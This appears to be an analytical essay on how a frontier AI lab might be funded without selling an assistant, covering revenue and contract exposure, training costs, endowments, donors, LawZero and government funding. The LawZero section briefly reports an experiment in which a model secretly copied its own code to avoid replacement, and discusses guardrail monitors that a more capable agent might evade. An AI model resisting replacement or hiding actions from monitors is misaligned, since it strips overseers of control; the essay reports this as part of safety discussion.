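Anthropic's shares would fall on the news. The special shares would stop a buyer from using the low price to take control, which is more protection than Etsy or Danone had. But they wouldn't protect employees' wealth. An employee with $44 million of Anthropic stock, the average at the offer price, would lose about $26 million if the valuation fell in proportion to revenue. Some employees would leave for a lab that still sold an assistant. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a rival. This rule keeps competitors' staff from voting on the trust, but it doesn't stop employees from resigning. The founders would also have a better chance of dissolving the trust if more employees wanted the decision reversed.

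The contracts would be the hardest problem. Without the assistant, Anthropic would have about $27 billion a year in revenue at its third-quarter rate, while its contracts commit it to spending $70.7 billion in the first year, by Zinner's account, and around $116 billion a year after that. If its remaining sales stayed flat, the cash and credit it had in September, plus the roughly $117 billion it kept from the listing, would cover the gap for about three and a half years, not counting salaries. Some of the credit might not be available to a company that had just lost most of its revenue.

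Suppliers that also finance Anthropic could widen the gap. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, and adds the interest to the debt each quarter. The rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent during a contractual "breach period". On the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.8 billion to the first year's interest. Google can tie part of its promised funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and $10 billion of the total promised remained after the listing. The directors' duty to balance profit against the public good does not bind either supplier, and would not be a defence in court if Anthropic failed to pay a bill.

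OpenAI would have less time, because losing 60 percent of its revenue would raise its quarterly operating loss from $10.9 billion to as much as $16.9 billion, depending on how much it saved by not running the assistant. The Foundation could lawfully accept this loss, appoint directors who agreed and defend them against every shareholder. But within a few months OpenAI would still need either new investors or suppliers willing to cancel their contracts.

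## Whether money without profit demands could be large enough

A lab that closed its largest product would need funders who don't expect a profit. Donors, foundations and governments already fund some AI research this way. Whether they could fund a whole lab depends on what it costs to run, and training models is only a small part of that cost.

### What a training run costs

Researchers measure a training run by the number of operations, or single additions and multiplications, that it takes. California's and New York's AI safety laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, the chip that labs commonly used in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and roughly 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

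10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

of one chip's time, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that comes to between $140 million and $210 million.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggest that this price is still about right. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI had an average of about 900,000 H100 equivalents and paid a little over $2 an hour for each. Prices had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026, which would make the run cost about $180 million.

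A lab that needed chips at short notice would pay more. Anthropic's lease from xAI, for up to $15 billion a year, covers a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s and part of a second one. Counting only the first data centre, that is at most $5.70 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, or $400 million for the run. Newer chips are more than twice as fast as the H100 but cost more to rent. Epoch AI finds that chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, and the shortage of 2026 has probably cancelled out about a year of that gain.

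Many of the best models cost less than this to train. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more, according to one reply to the post. But even five times as many operations would cost only about $900 million.

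### What the rest of the lab costs

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 equals the cost of about 55 runs at $180 million each, so most of the money must go to other things. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that labs use it for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

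The best public breakdown is an earlier Epoch AI estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Of about $7 billion, OpenAI spent about $2 billion on serving users and less than $1 billion on the final training of models it released. Nearly all the rest paid for experiments and other research.

The table estimates the yearly costs of two nonprofit labs that serve only scientists, using similar proportions. The small lab spends four times as much on experiments as on final training runs, and the large one nine times as much. The small lab has 300 staff who cost $1 million each, and the large one has 1,500 who cost $2 million each. The figures for data and for serving scientists are guesses.

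| Yearly cost | Small lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of 10^26 operations | $0.2bn (one run) | $0.4bn (two runs) |
| Experiments | $0.8bn | $3.6bn |
| Staff | $0.3bn | $3.0bn |
| Data and laboratory work | $0.1bn | $1.0bn |
| Serving scientists | $0.1bn | $2.0bn |
| Total | $1.5bn | $10.0bn |

An endowment is a fund that spends only part of its investment returns, so that it can last indefinitely. Endowments usually spend 4 to 5 percent of their value a year, so a lab needs an endowment equal to its yearly budget divided by that rate. A donor willing to use up the money could give much less. The last column below shows this smaller amount for a fund that earns 5 percent a year after inflation and is empty after ten years.

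| Yearly budget | Endowment paying 5% | Endowment paying 4% | Fund that lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5bn (small lab) | $30bn | $38bn | $12bn |
| $10bn (large lab) | $200bn | $250bn | $77bn |
| $40bn (Anthropic's compute alone) | $800bn | $1,000bn | $309bn |

The ten-year fund may be the better choice for AI. If the next decade matters as much as safety researchers believe, there is little added benefit in keeping a lab solvent until 2080.

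These calculations assume that costs rise only with inflation, but frontier labs' costs have risen far faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has grown about fourfold a year since, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. No endowment could keep up with that growth. Even if the large lab's costs grew by only 20 percent a year, a $200 billion endowment earning 9 percent a year would run out in the twelfth year.

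### Who could pay

| Source | Size | Speed of spending | What the funder can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $30m for LawZero, a safety nonprofit, at its launch | Immediate, but the lab must keep asking | Progress on an agreed project |
| Large endowments | $9bn a year at the Gates Foundation | Usually 4–5% a year | Work that fits the fund's purpose |
| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | Over $180bn in February 2026 | As fast as it can sell shares | Whatever its directors think serves its mission |
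| The Anthropic founders' pledge | $111bn at the offer price, $150bn on 2 December | Over years, as founders sell or donate shares | Whatever each founder wants |
| Governments | Up to C$300m for LawZero | In yearly budgets | Offices, jobs and computers in the country |

The Gates Foundation is among the largest charities in the world, and its entire 2026 budget, which pays for vaccines and much else, would not quite cover the large lab. The foundation plans to close in 2045 after spending about $200 billion, so there is a precedent for a fund that spends all its money. But existing endowments have other purposes, and their trustees would have to give up some of their current work to pay for an AI lab.

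Only two sources come close to the $200 billion to $250 billion that the large lab would need for a permanent endowment, and both consist of shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth more than $180 billion after OpenAI raised new money in February 2026. At 4 to 5 percent, $180 billion would yield $7 billion to $9 billion a year. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Most of the stake is therefore uncommitted, but the Foundation has not offered it to a science-only lab.

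Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. The pledged shares were worth $111 billion at the offer price and $150 billion at the closing price on 2 December. The larger sum could pay out $6 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The founders have pledged the money to what Fore calls "philanthropic causes", which could mean almost anything. Most of them still help to run Anthropic, and may hesitate to pay for a lab that competes with it for researchers.

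Together the two sources could pay for the large lab, with money left over. A smaller gift is easier to imagine, and a tenth of the founders' pledge, valued at the December price, would fund the small lab for more than ten years.

Other employees may also give. Anthropic encourages new hires to commit some of their equity to charity, and has announced a public benefit fund that will give company shares to charities and particular groups of people, according to *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). Many employees plan to put shares into charitable donation accounts, but American law sets no deadline for paying money out of these accounts, so a large gift in 2027 could take years to reach any laboratory.

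Many of these donors are sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Shultz is unhappy about this because he thinks the movement encourages rich people to believe they know better than everyone else where money should go. He weakens his case by relying on the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster whom most of the movement has disowned. But he has a point about accountability, because a lab that depends on three or four donors has to share their opinion of what matters, and the public can't vote those donors out.

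### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio's LawZero is the clearest attempt so far to build advanced AI without investors. Bengio founded it in Montreal in June 2025 because he worried about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. His *Introducing LawZero* describes an experiment in which a model learned that a new version was about to replace it and secretly copied its own code into that version's system.

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals and take no actions. It would try to explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action was harmful and blocking it if the probability was above a set limit (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When LawZero received a grant from the Gates Foundation, it said the system would move beyond imitating people and could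 also help with research such as drug discovery (LawZero, 2025).

This only partly resembles Hubinger's STEM AI, because a guardrail needs some model of people to recognise when an action would hurt or deceive someone. LawZero makes its system safer by leaving out goals, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out the model of people.

LawZero began with 15 staff and about $30 million, which Bengio expected to last 18 months. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says philanthropic backers gave $40 million at launch, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. By 2026 LawZero had about 30 staff. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) reports that it started raising money in February to grow to more than 200, and that Canada signed a letter of intent to help.

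In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero C$300 million (about US$215 million). LawZero (2026) described the amount as "up to" C$300 million, so some of it may never arrive. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computers in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

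The grant is about seven times what LawZero had at its launch, but one training run of 10^26 operations, at $180 million, would use more than four-fifths of it. LawZero initially spent about $1.3 million a year per employee. At that rate, a staff of 200 would use the whole grant in less than ten months. LawZero will presumably grow slowly, train smaller models and look for more money.

LawZero's results are still mostly research. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his latest work points to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks, and that his optimism had grown "by a big margin". He knows the work closely, but he also founded LawZero and had begun looking for money to expand it. The main test will be whether Scientist AI can catch a frontier agent that is trying to hide its actions.

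### What governments pay for

LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressure, yet it now depends on the governments of Canada and Germany. They do not want a return on their money, but they do want to strengthen "sovereign AI capacity" and depend less on foreign technology, as they agreed in February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names LawZero as a possible joint project. Canada's AI minister welcomed LawZero's funding as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms".

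None of this obliges LawZero to sell anything. Governments could still press it to help local companies, or to release a system before it is ready, and a new government could cancel the money. Having two governments as funders gives LawZero some protection, since one might keep funding it if the other stopped.

Public money for computers is also modest by a frontier lab's standards:

- Canada's 2025 budget set aside C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing. That averages about US$130 million a year, less than the cost of one 10^26 run, and many research groups will share it.
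- Britain paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100. If every chip worked on nothing else, a 10^26 run would take about 17 months.
- In the United States, the National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computers. The National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, and much of the computing comes from existing government machines and from companies.

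Safety programmes are smaller still. In July 2025 Canada joined Britain in supporting the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025). The fund began with about £15 million and had reached about £27 million by February 2026, partly because OpenAI contributed. Grants of this size can pay for good experiments on small models, but not for an AI lab.

Governments could spend far more on a civilian AI laboratory than they have chosen to. The large lab's $10 billion a year is less than half of NASA's budget.

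### Endowments made of AI shares

A science-only lab funded by gifts from the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's founders would not have to sell an assistant to the public. But OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to, because the value of the lab's endowment would depend on how much investors expected them to earn from such products.

The amounts can change quickly. Between the first trade on 19 November and the close on 25 November, the fall in Anthropic's shares cut the value of the founders' pledge from $150 billion to $111 billion. The loss would have paid for the large lab for almost four years. The shares then recovered, but a lab can't hire and dismiss researchers from week to week.

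Donors can reduce this risk by selling AI shares and buying a mix of other investments. This would take time, because the founders' pledge is larger than the $93.5 billion of shares that Anthropic sold in its IPO. A slump in AI would also make chips and researchers cheaper, so a lab might not have to shrink as much as its endowment did.

Selling the shares would also address a conflict of interest that nonprofit status alone does not remove. Suppose the science-only lab found evidence that general-purpose assistants were dangerous, and governments responded with rules that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent. The OpenAI Foundation would lose about $18 billion, nearly two years of the large lab's budget. It might still fund the lab, since its legal duty is to its mission. But the researchers would know that their findings could cost their funder money, much as Anthropic's employees know that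 a delay could reduce their own wealth.

The best time to arrange such a gift is probably while AI shares are expensive. A founder who sold $15 billion of shares near a peak and put the money in a separate fund would have secured a lab's funding for a decade, whatever happened to Anthropic afterwards. At the offer price, this would have taken nearly all of one founder's pledge, but several founders could share the cost.

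### Whether the lab would have to keep up

A science-only lab may not need the best model, because it does not have to win customers from Anthropic. A chemist cares whether a prediction about a molecule is right, so for specialised tools like AlphaFold, being a year behind in general ability hardly matters.

The large lab would also start close behind the leading companies. It would spend about $6 billion a year on compute, including the compute for serving scientists. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at between $6 billion and $7 billion, just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, and Anthropic was at the frontier that year. The nonprofit would also have far fewer users to serve, so more of its compute could go to research.

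A flat budget becomes a problem later, because as long as Anthropic's spending quadruples every year, a lab with such a budget falls another year behind every year. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks a lack of financing is unlikely to stop frontier labs in the near future. A shortage of chips might slow them. OpenAI and Anthropic already had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and if their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years. They could then grow only as fast as factories could make more chips, and a lab with a flat budget would fall behind more slowly.

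Kaplan's view offers more hope that a smaller lab could stay close. 机器之心 reports that he believes better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability, and that a developer might remain at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run. If he is right, a nonprofit could afford the run itself. But it would also need the algorithms, which companies mostly keep secret. It would have to rediscover them through its own experiments, hire people who know them, or wait for others to publish.

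A lab that compares itself with released models may also underestimate how far behind it is, because companies may keep better models secret. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

Lagging behind other labs matters much more for LawZero's guardrail than for a science tool. An AI that checks an agent's actions does not have to be as capable as the agent, because checking an action can be easier than planning it. But if the agent is two years ahead, it may find ways to cause harm that the guardrail does not detect. LawZero could build its guardrail on a stronger model from another lab, but it would then have to trust that model.

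Researchers may also refuse to work at a lab that is falling behind. The nonprofit can't offer shares, and the large lab would have only a fraction of Anthropic's compute. But the lab would need fewer than a tenth of the 20,900 researchers and engineers whom Zeki tracks. It could let them publish freely, and some scientists will accept lower pay for that. Anthropic's listing has also created many potential recruits who no longer need the money. LawZero's growth from 15 people to about 30 doesn't show whether enough researchers would join, because until September it could not have paid for many more.

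The lab's influence would depend on what it was trying to change. It could give regulators evidence from people with nothing to sell, provided its models were recent enough for the evidence to apply, but it could not show other companies that a careful business can make money, as Anthropic hopes to do. If Scientist AI worked, commercial labs could adopt it without being funded the way LawZero is.

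However, if training is cheap enough for a charity to build a strong model, it is also cheap enough for a careless company or a hostile government. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A nonprofit lab could make the problem worse by publishing its algorithms to help science, so it might have to keep some of its best work secret even without a commercial reason to.
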